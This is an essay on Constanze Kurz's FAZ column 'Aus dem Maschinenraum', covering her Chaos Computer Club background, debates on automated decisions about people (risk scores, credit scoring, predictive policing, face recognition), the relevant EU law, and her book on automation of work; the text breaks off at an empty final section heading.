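# Constanze Kurz's newspaper column "Aus dem Maschinenraum" on algorithms and AI

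## The column, its author and the newspaper

"Aus dem Maschinenraum" ("From the Engine Room") was a fortnightly column about computers, surveillance and the politics of technology. The German computer scientist Constanze Kurz wrote it from 2010 to 2019 for the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), a conservative national daily. It ran in the paper's culture and debate section, the Feuilleton, alongside book reviews, theatre criticism and essays by professors. Kurz is also a volunteer spokesperson for the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), Europe's largest association of hackers, which makes her an unusual columnist for such a paper.

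The column's title means "From the engine room", and Kurz wrote as someone who knows the machinery, for readers who depend on it but rarely see it. Most Feuilleton readers presumably come for the culture and have no technical training. The header of a 2021 clipping from the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung lists a print run of 205,359 copies and a reach of 860,454 readers, about four per copy. These figures cover the whole paper and date from two years after the column ended. German dailies lost circulation throughout the 2010s, so Kurz's potential audience was probably larger when the column began.

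The dates given for the column, 2010 to 2019, come from speakers' biographies. They appear in the London Speaker Bureau's *Dr. Constanze Kurz*, a profile for event organisers, and in Digital X's *Dr. Constanze Kurz*. The two profiles share a nearly identical sentence and probably go back to one text, so the second adds little evidence. Neither gives a day or month for the first or last instalment. Kurz was on the programme of the Austrian festival Elevate in March 2017, and Elevate's *Constanze Kurz* lists the column as current, which fits these dates. But the same sentence appears on other, undated Elevate pages, so it doesn't help establish when the column ended. At one column a fortnight, eight to ten years would make about 200 to 260 instalments, if Kurz never skipped one.

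In describing Kurz's column, blogs and essays together, the London Speaker Bureau mentions security holes and monopolies in new technology, and democratic alternatives to them. This is at best a rough guide to the column's themes, because the description also covers her other writing and is meant to recommend her as a speaker.

### Constanze Kurz and the Chaos Computer Club

Kurz, an East Berliner, was born in 1974. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, traces her interest in technology to her father's work as an engineer and her own time at vocational college. The East German secret police took an interest in her family because it had relatives who worked in the church. After school, Kurz began a degree in economics, which seemed the sensible choice in the years after reunification, and then switched to computing. Her doctorate is from the Humboldt University of Berlin, according to *Constanze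 Kurz*, her entry in the computer science bibliography dblp. Her dissertation is on voting computers and electronic voting systems.

Before the column began, Kurz had already worked on a related subject, voting computers. Their software produces results that bind everyone, but hardly anyone can inspect it, and voters cannot see whether it has counted correctly. Kurz also worked on this problem for the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled in March 2009 that Germany's use of such machines had been unconstitutional because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without expert knowledge.

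The court called on her repeatedly. Whistleblower-Netzwerk's *Constanze Kurz* lists five sets of proceedings: on voting computers, data retention (telecom companies' duty to store customers' connection data), the anti-terror database, the law on hacking, and the statute of the Federal Criminal Police Office. InfoConDB's *Constanze Kurz*, an entry in a directory of hacker conferences, describes her contributions as co-authored technical analyses and notes that the police statute involved the covert infiltration of computers. Such analyses explain to judges what a technology can do, including capabilities its operators may not have mentioned.

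From 2010 to 2013 Kurz also sat on the Bundestag's inquiry commission on the internet and digital society, which included both members of parliament and outside experts. The Left party's parliamentary group nominated her. During the column's first few years, she was both a regular FAZ contributor and an expert chosen by the party furthest from the newspaper's politics.

Kurz's paid work in those years was mostly academic. According to the London Speaker Bureau, she was a researcher at the Humboldt University from 2005 to 2011, in a group on computing in education and society, and then led research projects at Berlin's University of Applied Sciences (HTW) until September 2014. Early in 2015 she joined netzpolitik.org, a news site on digital rights. She also published several books while writing the column, most of them with Frank Rieger, another member of the CCC. The most relevant here is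 *Arbeitsfrei* (2013), about the machines that replace human labour. With colleagues from the German Informatics Society, she also wrote a smaller series, *Gewissensbits*, which presents short ethical dilemmas for computer professionals. dblp lists it under the subtitle "wie würden Sie urteilen?" ("how would you judge?"). By 2022 it had run for thirteen years.

Kurz is best known for her role at the CCC. The club uses "hacker" to mean someone who takes a system apart to find out what it really does. It dates from September 1981, when Wau Holland and others met in the West Berlin offices of the newspaper Die Tageszeitung, and it became famous in 1984. Members had found a security flaw in Bildschirmtext, an online service run by the German post office, and had given the post office proof, but it kept assuring the public that the system was safe. The hackers then used the flaw to make a Hamburg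 bank pay the club 134,000 marks, and returned the money the next day in front of the press.

In October 2011, when the column was in its second year, the CCC published an analysis of the "state trojan", a program that German police secretly installed on suspects' computers to listen in on internet calls. The Constitutional Court had permitted such programs only for tapping calls. This one could also take screenshots and run any further code its controllers sent, and the commands were sent unencrypted. The CCC was working much as it had in 1984, by testing official assurances against the technology itself and publishing the results.

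### Schirrmacher's Feuilleton

The FAZ is run by a small board of publishers rather than a single editor-in-chief. From the 1990s until 2014, Frank Schirrmacher was the board member responsible for the Feuilleton. The masthead above Nassehi (2014), *Wer hat die privaten Daten verraten?*, lists Schirrmacher and four others. The article is a fair example of what the section printed in those years. In it, the sociologist Armin Nassehi argued that enthusiasm for the net as a social tool was turning into fear for private life, and that big data endangered personal autonomy.

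The journalist Jakob Augstein, an admirer of Schirrmacher, gives the fullest explanation of how such a section came to have room for hackers. His account introduces *Reclaim Autonomy* (Augstein, 2017), a volume that grew out of a conference for Schirrmacher's friends and companions, held in his memory two years after his death. Kurz was among the guests, and she and Rieger have a chapter in the book. According to Augstein, Schirrmacher recognised earlier than others that digitalisation had a totalitarian side, which called for an equally comprehensive answer, and he used his Feuilleton to develop a critique of digital modernity. Schirrmacher was not left-wing, but the financial crisis had shaken his conservatism, and in Augstein's view, defending human autonomy against data companies and intelligence agencies turned out to be a left-wing project.

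If this is right, it helps explain why the FAZ gave a hacker a column. Schirrmacher wanted to argue about machines in the part of the paper where Germans argue about ideas, and for that he needed people who understood machines. Augstein counts Kurz among Schirrmacher's wider circle but does not say who offered her the column, so Schirrmacher's role is an inference. The timing supports it. Michael Seemann, a writer on internet culture, recalls that Schirrmacher invited him early in 2010 to write the blog CTRL-Verlust ("loss of control") for the FAZ, in the book that later grew out of it. His arrangement ended after half a year in a quarrel with the editors, while Kurz's lasted about nine years.

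Outsiders noticed the recruiting at the time. One German blogger had been calling the FAZ the central organ of the nerds, mostly as a joke, and then looked for evidence. The resulting post, republished by Edge as *The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (2010), names Schirrmacher as the driving force and cites his full-page defence of nerds before an election and an article by Rieger. It also mentions the issue of 27 June 2000, when the Feuilleton filled its pages with an extract from the code of the human genome. This was part of the "third culture", a campaign by the American literary agent John Brockman to bring scientists into the debates of the humanities. Brockman also runs Edge, so he had his own reasons to reprint the post. The blogger welcomed the new subject, which Germany had neglected, but complained that contempt for online culture kept appearing elsewhere in the paper.

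Others were less friendly. In *Bei der Linken abgeguckt* ("copied from the left"), a satire for the left-wing weekly Jungle World, Jörg Sundermeier imagined a scene in November 2012 with the Feuilleton's editors behind barricades of newsprint and a "Subcomandante" writing on the depravity of banks. He argued that the FAZ had borrowed the left's criticism of capitalism and would remain the FAZ. Marcel Weiß, who blogs about the internet economy, objected on grounds of quality in *Wenn die FAZ über Google auf Englisch* (2014). He passed on the theorist Benjamin Bratton's verdict on a Feuilleton article about Google by Shoshana Zuboff: "just bad in multiple dimensions at once".

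Neither critic was writing about Kurz, but Weiß's complaint is still relevant to her column, because editors of a section that sets out to warn against technology can easily be tempted to print weak warnings along with strong ones. Kurz's technical training should have been some protection against that, though whether it was has to be judged separately for each argument.

Schirrmacher died in 2014, and Augstein writes of a great intellectual project cut short. But the column continued for about five more years, so his successors must have found it worth keeping, whatever part he had in starting it.

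### Algorithms and automated decisions

Much of the debate to which the column belonged is about the word "algorithm". In the strict sense, an algorithm is a fixed sequence of steps that turns an input into an output, with or without a computer. An essay in Eurozine gives a sorting method and the instructions for an IKEA bookshelf as examples. Its author admits to helping mystify the term after reading that the makers of a film-recommendation program no longer understood its internal logic. "Software" would often have worked just as well, but that word suggests dusty floppy disks, and "algorithm" sounds more sinister.

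The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ) used the word "algorithm" in the same loose way. In a March 2019 article reprinted in the newspaper's *Arbeit der Zukunft* (2019), Hanno Beck describes an algorithm as a rule of action that solves problems automatically, then discusses programs that pick job applicants, estimate creditworthiness or advise judges on parole. In public debate the word now covers any software that ranks, scores or decides.

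This looseness hides where a fault lies. One of Beck's examples is a company that defines its best applicant by the number of hours worked. Women, who more often cut their hours for family reasons, will then do worse. The sequence of steps may be flawless, but the trouble is in the target, which somebody in the company chose, so a complaint about "the algorithm" is really about the employer.

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or prepares so fully that a human only confirms it. The second half of this definition is contentious because many organisations keep a human in the process and therefore regard the decision as human. Lina Dencik, a scholar of data and social justice, rejected that view at a conference on AI in the welfare state, which the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung covered in the same collection. She argued that the "human in the loop" is mainly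 there to take the blame and has no real power to influence the result.

Schirrmacher's favourite illustration of the same worry was the closure of Europe's airspace after an Icelandic volcano erupted in April 2010. As Augstein retells Schirrmacher's article, there were no measurements of the ash, only a simulation from a computing centre in Britain, and the officials had no discretion left and had to act like algorithms.

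The story is striking but proves a bit less than Augstein wants. He himself mentions the orders, regulations and routines that the officials were following. People had written the rules that gave the simulation its force. Under different rules, the same simulation would have been one piece of evidence among several. This is the more useful lesson for software that decides about individuals, because a parliament or a court can change such rules.

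### A column from before ChatGPT

The column ended in 2019, so it does not cover ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, or anything that followed. ChatGPT's release brought the general public into contact with generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or code from patterns learned in large bodies of data.

The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung collection of 2019 shows what the paper's readers understood by AI in the column's last year. Joachim Müller-Jung reported on Chinese researchers who had trained a neural network on the records of more than 1.3 million visits to a children's hospital. Its diagnoses agreed with the doctors' in 79 to 98 per cent of cases, but nobody could tell how it had reached them. Georg Giersberg visited an Austrian steel company whose wire mill had 2,000 sensors but was still gathering enough data for pattern recognition to work. He wrote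 that robots were no match for human intelligence and would not be for the foreseeable future. The systems in both reports classified things and made predictions, each within a narrow field.

An argument from those years about who is responsible for a decision can still apply after the software that prompted it is gone, because it concerns the institution that uses the software. Statements about what machines cannot do become outdated much faster and need to be cited with their date. Kurz was certainly discussing AI in public while the column ran. The contents list of FIfF (2019), the journal of a German association of computer professionals for peace and social responsibility, includes her on a 2018 panel about AI's theoretical limits and practical possibilities. But that panel was at a conference, and her views on generative AI come from talks and articles after 2019, when the column had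 ended.

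## Software that decides about people: who answers for it and who can check it

If the Constitutional Court's standard for voting computers were applied to software that scores borrowers or picks faces out of a crowd, it would require accountability and transparency. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body has to justify a decision, correct it and answer for any harm. Transparency means that those affected, or someone acting for them, can find out that a system is in use, what data it draws on and what rules it follows.

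It is hard to document how far Kurz pressed these demands in the column. No dated instalment on predictive policing, credit scoring, face recognition, welfare offices or upload filters has been found, so the arguments on those subjects come from other people, and the objections were not necessarily aimed at Kurz. The only dated FAZ piece by Kurz that has been found, from 18 February 2011, is about war. Perlentaucher's *Heute in den Feuilletons* (2011), a daily digest of German culture pages, summarises it in one sentence. According to this summary, Kurz considered talk of "cyberwars" rather silly because the real computer wars were those in which armies used computer-controlled weapons. It is unclear from the digest whether the piece was an instalment of the column. At most, the summary shows Kurz directing readers' attention from an alarming word to machines already in use, which is a sensible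 way to approach automated decisions too.

### From data to appeal

A toy program described in the Eurozine essay on black boxes has most of the parts of an automated decision. In 2008 the essay's author wrote a Twitter bot that followed its own followers back but ignored spammers. The bot checked each account for signs of spam, such as whether more than 17 of its last 20 tweets contained a link and whether its description included words like "free" or "credit". It added a point for each yes, subtracted one for each no, and treated anyone with three or more points as a spammer. The tweets are the data, the total is the score and three is the threshold. In machine learning, the programmer still starts from features that might matter, but trial and error on known examples determines how much each one counts.

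Now suppose that the program rates a prisoner instead of a Twitter account, and that a judge has to decide on early release.

The data come from police and court files, which contain only the crimes that somebody reported or an officer noticed. *Predictive Policing*, an article from the German civil liberties association Humanistische Union, raises this problem for crime-forecasting software. Officers record more crime where they patrol more, so the files partly reflect where officers were sent.

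The program calculates a score from such files, for example a 70 per cent risk of reoffending. Lecture slides by the Algorithm Accountability Lab (2016), a research group in Kaiserslautern, explain that this means 70 out of 100 people "just like" the prisoner in the features the program uses will reoffend. It does not mean that if he were a cat with seven lives, he would reoffend in five of them. The slides call this algorithmic *Sippenhaftung*, the punishment of relatives for one family member's crime, except that this prisoner has never met his "relatives" and doesn't know how the program chose them. The 70 per cent may be accurate for the group, but the judge cannot tell from it whether this man is one of the 70 who will reoffend or one of the 30 who won't.

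Somebody also has to decide at what score a prisoner counts as dangerous. A lower threshold keeps more future offenders in prison, along with more people who would have done nothing. Data cannot settle how many harmless people a society should accept keeping in prison for each future offender it keeps there. If the manufacturer presets the threshold and nobody changes it, an engineer has made a decision that belongs to a parliament or a court.

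Judges are formally free to ignore the result, but the Kaiserslautern slides give reasons why this freedom may mean little. Judges have limited attention, and good professional practice may come to require using the software. Most importantly, a judge who wrongly overrides the recommendation is in much more trouble than one who wrongly follows it. This complicates Dencik's view that the human in the loop is there to take the blame, because a judge who follows the software has a good chance of avoiding blame.

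Finally, the prisoner can appeal, but only against reasons he knows. People with a credit score may know very little about the reasons for it. Schufa, Germany's best-known credit agency, sells ratings of private individuals to banks and other companies, and a bad rating can prevent someone from getting a flat, a phone contract or a loan. Kunow (2021) wrote in *Das Geschäft mit den Scores* that it is almost impossible to trace how Schufa arrives at a rating. According to an article in FIfF (2021), this was because trade secret law allowed Schufa to withhold its criteria and algorithms. Outsiders could only run tests with volunteers, as the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch did.

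Everyone involved has an excuse. The manufacturer can say it only sold a forecast, the ministry can say it bought a recognised product and left the decision to the judge, and the judge can say they followed accepted practice. Even if all of this is true, the prisoner has nobody to hold responsible.

Spielkamp (2023), in *Diese Option ist im System nicht möglich* ("this option is not available in the system"), insists that people remain responsible, because the software carries out a decision model that people designed. A self-driving car avoids obstacles because its developers decided that it should. This is true, but it doesn't tell the prisoner which person to sue. Large programs have many authors, and in 1967 the AI researcher Marvin Minsky objected to the saying that a program only does what its programmer told it to: "There isn't any one programmer." In FIfF (2018), Julia Krüger focused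 on the companies that hold the data. They decide what the programs search for and why, and they also control the data that anyone would need to check the results.

The most practical solution is probably to make the operator answer to the person affected, regardless of what it can later recover from the manufacturer. The operator chose the system, can see how it affects people and can switch it off.

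### Forecasting burglaries

Police forecasting software is harder to criticize than the prisoner's score, because the German programs of the 2010s, such as PRECOBS, mostly made predictions about places. They relied on the "near-repeat" pattern, in which further burglaries are more likely nearby soon after the first.

In *Predictive Policing* (2019), Egbert and Krasmann studied the software's adoption in the German-speaking countries through 45 interviews, nine periods of observation and 353 documents. They found that police forces had introduced it largely because rising burglary figures had become a political problem; a minister under pressure could point to the purchase as a response. They also found that the software came with a promise to make police work more effective, even to revolutionise it.

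It is difficult to establish whether the purchase worked, and the Austrian Parliament's briefing *Algorithmische Polizei* gives a reason. If officers drive to a predicted crime scene and nothing happens, the prediction may have been right and the officers scared off a burglar, or there may never have been one. A fair test would need comparable areas where the program predicts burglaries but the police send no extra officers, which a police chief might find hard to justify to residents.

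In 2018, the think tank interface concluded that predictive policing, as then practised in six German states, did not infringe civil rights and had potential, although its effect on crime could hardly be proved. That seems reasonable for maps of burglary risk, but it does not carry over to software that rates individuals, where one person bears the consequences of an error. *Vorhersagen und Entscheiden* (2022), by the sociologists Simon Egbert, Elena Esposito and Maximilian Heimstädt, found that officers could understand some predictive policing programs better than others. A police force whose staff cannot understand its program may therefore have been able to choose a clearer one.

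### False alarms and the Südkreuz trial

Face recognition in public places usually means software that analyses bodily features, such as faces or gait, to pick out particular people in a crowd. AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition as a Trojan horse* (2025) calls this remote biometric identification. The software estimates how similar two faces are but does not establish that they belong to the same person, so once again somebody has to set the threshold for a match.

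Even a good system can produce mostly false alarms. To take an invented example, suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and the police are looking for 10 of them. If the system recognises 80 per cent of wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it will find 8 of the 10 but also flag about 100 people who are not wanted. Only 8 of the roughly 108 alarms, or about 7 per cent, will be right.

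If *p* is the share of wanted people in the crowd, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*). This share depends heavily on *p*, which no manufacturer can change. If 1,000 of the 100,000 people were wanted, about 89 per cent of the same system's alarms would be correct. With 10 wanted people, cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would still leave more false alarms than correct ones.

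The two rates in the example are close to those the German interior ministry announced in October 2018. The federal police had tested three face recognition systems at Südkreuz station in Berlin for a year from August 2017, with about 300 volunteers standing in for wanted people. The ministry reported a hit rate above 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent, and concluded that the systems had proved effective and could be used widely.

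The CCC accused the ministry of making the results look better than they were. It objected that the hit rate of more than 80 per cent came from pooling the three systems, while the best single one had averaged 68.5 per cent. If an alarm from any one system counts, pooling increases both hits and false alarms. The club put the false-alarm rate at 0.67 per cent, which would mean some 600 false alarms a day at a station with about 90,000 daily passengers. In the invented example, only about one alarm in 85 would be correct at that rate.

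The ministry's side can reasonably reply that an alarm does not amount to an arrest. An officer can compare two photographs in seconds, and finding eight wanted people may be worth 100 such checks. The strength of this reply depends on whether someone really does look, with enough time and freedom to say no.

According to Verfassungsblog's *Aber die Journalisten dürfen das doch auch* (2026), a German bill of 2026 on searching for faces online would allow the police to compare faces with databases of billions of images. The post says the draft section 98d of the code of criminal procedure does not specify which data the police may use, how reliable the system must be or who checks the hits. It also argues that journalists are on uncertain legal ground when they run such searches, so their example does not justify the plan, as its defenders often claim. Because wanted people make up a tiny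 share of a database of billions, a false-alarm rate that works in a railway station would be too high for these searches.

### Were computers ever transparent?

The Eurozine essay makes a serious case against the demand for transparency. It argues that critics are wrong to write as if people understood their software before machine learning. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might understand a machine's behaviour only long after their criticism could make a difference. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described huge programs whose original authors had mostly moved on by the time anyone used them. He later doubted that anyone could properly understand Globus, a simulation of the world economy with about 10,000 lines of code, a fifth of what an average iPhone app had in 2013.

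People are opaque too. A bookseller can explain a recommendation, but the explanation may have little to do with what prompted it. The essay's author sees no reason to hold software to a stricter standard than brains, or than general anaesthetics, which doctors use without fully knowing why they work.

Requiring explanations can even make things worse. A research program from 2016 identified birds in photographs and gave reasons, for example that a bird was a Kentucky warbler because it was yellow with a black cheek patch and a black crown. One system named the bird and a second then chose a suitable description, so the reasons did not describe how the first had reached its answer. A company with something to hide could attach explanations of this kind to its loan refusals, and its customers would no longer notice that they lacked a real one.

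As an alternative, aircraft makers have several teams write different software for the same task and run it partly on different hardware. In a triple system, two matching results can override the third. Testers also try out programs without looking at the code, much as a buyer test-drives a used car. On large, messy tasks, they find more mistakes this way than by logical proof.

These arguments are persuasive against anyone who thinks reading the source code is enough, but they weaken the demand for transparency less than they first seem to. The calculation about the railway station required only a hit rate, a false-alarm rate and an estimate of how many wanted people pass by, not the source code. Somebody has to measure the first two by testing and publish them honestly, which is what the Südkreuz dispute was about. Likewise, a prisoner gains more from knowing the data, the target and the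 threshold than from reading 10,000 lines of Fortran.

The history also gives reason for concern. Weizenbaum feared that nobody would know the criteria behind important decisions, and that nobody would dare to change old programs they no longer understood. The essay concedes that customers can leave a bank whose software behaves idiotically, but prisoners cannot choose the program that rates them, and borrowers can do little about their credit score. The makers of such programs therefore have less reason to correct their mistakes than aircraft makers, whose failures everybody sees.

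A second objection is that people can game rules they know. In the Twitter bot example, a spammer who learns that an account loses a point for posting more than 17 links in 20 tweets will post 17. This is a good reason to keep some details of fraud detection from the public, though hardly from a court or an auditor. The objection is weaker for credit scores, because if borrowers start paying bills on time to improve their score, the lender gets what it wanted. Secrecy mainly protects features that are easy to fake, which are not very good evidence anyway.

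Wagner (2021) defends scoring itself in *Scoring ist nicht neu, sondern uralt*. He defines it as an algorithm assigning a number to a person, and points out that early states already sorted people by easily visible features to recruit soldiers and collect taxes. He argues that democracies can learn from that experience how to design useful and acceptable scores.

Perhaps they can, but acceptance depends on people knowing what goes into the score. In 2012 Schufa's plan to collect data from Facebook became public, and the company dropped it after an outcry that was possible only because people had learned of the plan. A year later, Meister reported in *Willst du einen Kredit?* on netzpolitik.org that other companies had gone ahead with the idea. One of them, Lenddo, looked at applicants' Facebook friends. At Lenddo, the "relatives" of the Kaiserslautern slides were real acquaintances, and borrowers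 had to answer for them.

### What the law requires

European law now provides several of the protections that the prisoner lacked. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions allowed by statute. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still demand that a human step in and can contest the result.

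Schufa argued that the rule on "solely" automated decisions did not apply to it because it merely supplied a score and the bank made the decision. The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023, ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. Otherwise applicants could not get an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have to. In an Austrian case in February 2025, the court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs both sides' interests. The complaint in FIfF about Schufa's secrets is therefore partly out of date.

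Germany's Constitutional Court issued the country's main ruling on police use of such software in February 2023. It struck down Hamburg's rules on automated data analysis and limited those of Hesse, whose police were already using software from the American company Palantir. The court allowed such analysis but held that the more deeply a method intrudes on people's lives, the more serious and concrete the danger must be before the police may use it. It also required special safeguards for self-learning systems, because people may be unable to trace how these systems reach their results.

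In copyright, by contrast, EU legislators have asked for automated decisions about what people may say. Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive requires platforms to filter uploads for protected material and, if necessary, block them before publication. Verfassungsblog's *Filtering fundamental rights* (2022) describes this as leaving software to balance free expression against intellectual property. The EU Court of Justice gave its approval in April 2022.

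The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to addressing the step-by-step problem. It classes as high-risk many systems that assess creditworthiness, eligibility for welfare benefits or the likelihood of reoffending, as well as remote biometric identification. Providers must document these systems, control the quality of the data and keep logs. The people who supervise the systems must be able to override the results and must be aware that they may be tempted to trust them too much, which is the judge's problem in the Kaiserslautern slides. The Act also gives those affected a right to an explanation in many cases. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for the uses named here. Since February 2025, the Act has banned using only a personality profile to predict that someone will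 commit a crime, and building face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet. The ban on building such databases could become a problem for the German bill.

### Cameras that look for behaviour

On 17 October 2026, seven years after the column ended, Kurz was on the programme of a congress run by Jugend hackt, which teaches young people to code. According to its abstract, the talk, *Anonymität 404* (Kurz, 2026), covers the introduction of AI-controlled surveillance in public places and what it may mean for everyday life when people set off such a system by "conspicuous behaviour", such as wandering about aimlessly or appearing repeatedly.

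The abstract is two sentences long, so it supports only a modest claim about continuity. Kurz was again explaining how a machine works to people who would have to live with it, as the technical analyses of voting computers had done for judges. The concern about being watched in public also matches the CCC's objection to the Südkreuz trial.

But the Südkreuz figures cannot show whether the behaviour a camera reports should count as suspicious. Testers can count how often a face recognition system takes one person for another. A camera that reports a man for walking up and down a platform may have detected his movement correctly, but he may have missed his train or have nowhere to sleep. If it is a mistake to treat his walk as suspicious, the person who put "aimless wandering" on the list made that mistake before the camera was switched on.

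## Automation of work and control over the machines

No dated column by Kurz on robots, self-driving cars or automated trading has turned up. She made her most detailed argument about machines and work in the book *Arbeitsfrei* (Kurz and Rieger, 2013), whose subtitle describes a journey to "the machines that replace us". The German title normally means having the day off, which leaves open whether a world with less work is a threat or a holiday. Kurz and Rieger's method resembles that of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC). They write that a hacker first analyses the system he wants to put to his own use, and they likewise wanted to understand how production works today before predicting anything.

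In October 2013, the month the book came out, the two also wrote in the Berlin daily taz about Baxter, an industrial robot. Workers teach Baxter by showing it what to do, and it looks sad when something goes wrong. Most earlier robots could not see, feel or find their way around, so factories had to arrange the workplace to suit them. Baxter illustrates the change the book expects, in which better sensors and image processing let robots work next to people, as colleagues and competitors. Baxter sold poorly, and its American maker, Rethink Robotics, closed in 2018.

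### From grain to bread

The first half of the book follows a loaf of bread from the field through the mill and the bakery to the warehouse, with detours to a combine harvester factory, a printing works and an oil refinery. Kurz and Rieger chose food because its production has already gone through the changes they expect in other industries. At the start of the nineteenth century, a farmer with a steel plough and a horse could feed a handful of people, while a farmer with modern machinery can feed hundreds. About 150 years before the book appeared, more than half of all German adults, and quite a few children, worked on farms or in mills and bakeries. By 2013, fewer than 5 per cent of people worked in farming.

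Machines had taken over most of the physical work from harvest to packaging. Harvesting needs a fraction of the workers it once did. Milling, which gets the longest chapter in this half of the book, has moved from grinding stones to fully automatic plants. Bakeries have automatic baking lines, and hardly anyone works in the halls where the packaging is printed.

People still build and repair the machines. One chapter is about these modern "mill doctors", named after the old German term for craftsmen who kept mills running. Otherwise, people feed the machines, keep to their pace and do whatever a machine cannot yet do cheaply.

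Whether a job survives depends on what a machine costs as well as what it can do. Kurz and Rieger hold that a wage should at least be enough to live on. Once a machine costs less than that, no acceptable pay cut can save the job. They add that companies often reach this point by rearranging the whole process to suit machines. The sociologist Butollo (2018) gives an example in *Automatisierungsdividende und gesellschaftliche Teilhabe*. Customers of banks and insurers type their details into an online form and software suggests a product, so the companies did not need to build a robot clerk.

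The book's introduction is clearer about who lost from automation than about who gained. Skilled workers became machine minders, often on low pay, and their knowledge disappeared because production no longer needed it. Kurz and Rieger compare their experience to that of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. But people who buy bread have presumably gained too, because food became cheaper, and a full account would have to weigh that against the worse jobs.

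### The cotton gin

Kurz and Rieger do not blame the machines for the losses. In their reading, the Luddites and the farm labourers who rioted after them attacked machines, but their real grievance was economic. Parliament had let landowners enclose common land where the landless had grown food, partly so that larger fields in fewer hands would make better use of the new machinery.

Their most striking example is the cotton gin of 1793, a simple device that combs the seeds out of cotton. An enslaved worker needed a ten-hour day to clean one pound by hand, and the machine raised this output up to twenty-five times. Slavery had been declining for economic reasons, but cotton now became so profitable that planters opened up huge new areas, and the number of enslaved people multiplied within a short time. Meanwhile, the British poor could afford new clothes. Kurz and Rieger conclude that a society's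 existing power relations and conventions determine what follows when a technology creates a new market.

The example supports that conclusion well, but it is less suited to a book about machines that replace people. In their research overview, the economists Jurkat, Klump and Schneider distinguish three effects of industrial robots. A machine can take over a task (substitution), lower costs so that the business grows and needs more people for the remaining tasks (productivity), or create new tasks (reinstatement). The cotton gin took over the combing, but the demand it added for field labour was far greater. The number of tasks that machines can do is therefore a poor guide to how many people will have work, and it doesn't show whether anyone would want that work.

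### The forecast and the job figures

Kurz and Rieger's boldest prediction was that changes as large as those in farming lay directly ahead in very many occupations, and would be far faster and more radical. They expected automation to extend to thinking, through many small programs rather than a science-fiction mind. Each program would be "dumber" than a person but much quicker and more efficient, and the data from digitised workplaces would make such programs practical.

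The authors write that the severity of earlier upheavals depended mainly on how fast a technology spread and how many people it affected. Even a very large change can be bearable if it is slow enough. Farming's decline from 50 to 5 per cent of the workforce over 150 years averages only about 1.5 per cent a year. If people work for 45 years and a trade employs equal numbers of every age, about 2.2 per cent of its workers retire each year. Such a trade could shrink as slowly as farming did without dismissing anyone, as long as it hired fewer young people, but shrinking by 5 per cent a year would require dismissals.

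Automation has so far reduced jobs in German industry slowly. Butollo cites a study by the Institute for Employment Research, which found that robots accounted for 23 per cent of the decline in industrial employment between 1994 and 2014. This amounts to 275,000 jobs, or fewer than 14,000 a year. Companies mostly left posts empty when people retired, and growth in services made up for the loss. Industrial workers still feared for their jobs, although these had become more secure, and their wages fell.

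Butollo's figures on logistics conflict with the book's description of transport and warehouses as increasingly empty of people. By 2017 the sector employed 2.85 million people in Germany, more than three times as many as the car industry. But about half of them had unskilled or semi-skilled jobs, most of which were poorly paid. Kurz and Rieger were wrong about the number of jobs in logistics, at least for the next few years, but right about the kind of work.

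The historian Aaron Benanav raises a broader objection in an interview with Jacobin (2021). If robots were replacing people quickly, output per hour of work would also be rising quickly, but it was rising more slowly than in the past. Benanav grants that good jobs are hard to find but thinks automation theorists have misunderstood why. The slow growth in output per hour is strong evidence against a wave of automation across the whole economy in the 2010s. It is weaker evidence about single industries, because the average can hide fast automation in factories when their former workers move into care or delivery jobs, where output per hour barely grows.

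The fear of replacement is much older than the book. In *Die Ersetzung des Menschen?*, Hessler (2015) traces the West German debate about factory automation in the 1950s and 1960s, using the FAZ among other sources. People spoke of "electronic brains" and worried that machines would take over thinking, which had until then seemed to set humans apart. Partly to defend their own work, engineers replied in their association's journal that man would remain the master. Hessler finds similar fears with every new wave of automation.

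That history is a reason for caution about predicting dates, but it does not show that the fear is always wrong. Butollo makes this point about an attempt in the early 1990s to run whole factories by computer. Some of the systems were too rigid to pay off, and many people took this as proof that factories would never run without workers. Parts of the technology then spread with little notice. He also considers software more important than humanoid robots. By 2018, speech recognition was already taking meter readings over the phone, a job call centres used to do.

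Most of the evidence so far predates generative AI. Three studies from 2026 cover the period since, with conflicting results. *No Widespread Displacement …*, by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than elsewhere since late 2022, but found no drop in total headcount. A Statistics Canada study, covered by the news site Head Topics in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations that AI hardly affects, which suggests that something else is at least partly responsible.

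The French result looks like the slow kind of decline, in which workers keep their jobs but young people aren't hired. The American result is compatible with this. If so, the effect will appear late in overall unemployment figures, and older workers may not notice it at all. The Canadian study is a good reason to be cautious about this interpretation.

None of the three studies can confirm or refute *Arbeitsfrei*. They cover a few years and mainly measure employment or hiring, whereas Kurz and Rieger predicted a transformation as large as the one in farming, along with a loss of skill and an unequal division of the gains. A skilled worker who becomes a machine minder still has a job, so a study that counts jobs cannot detect the change.

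### Who gets the gains

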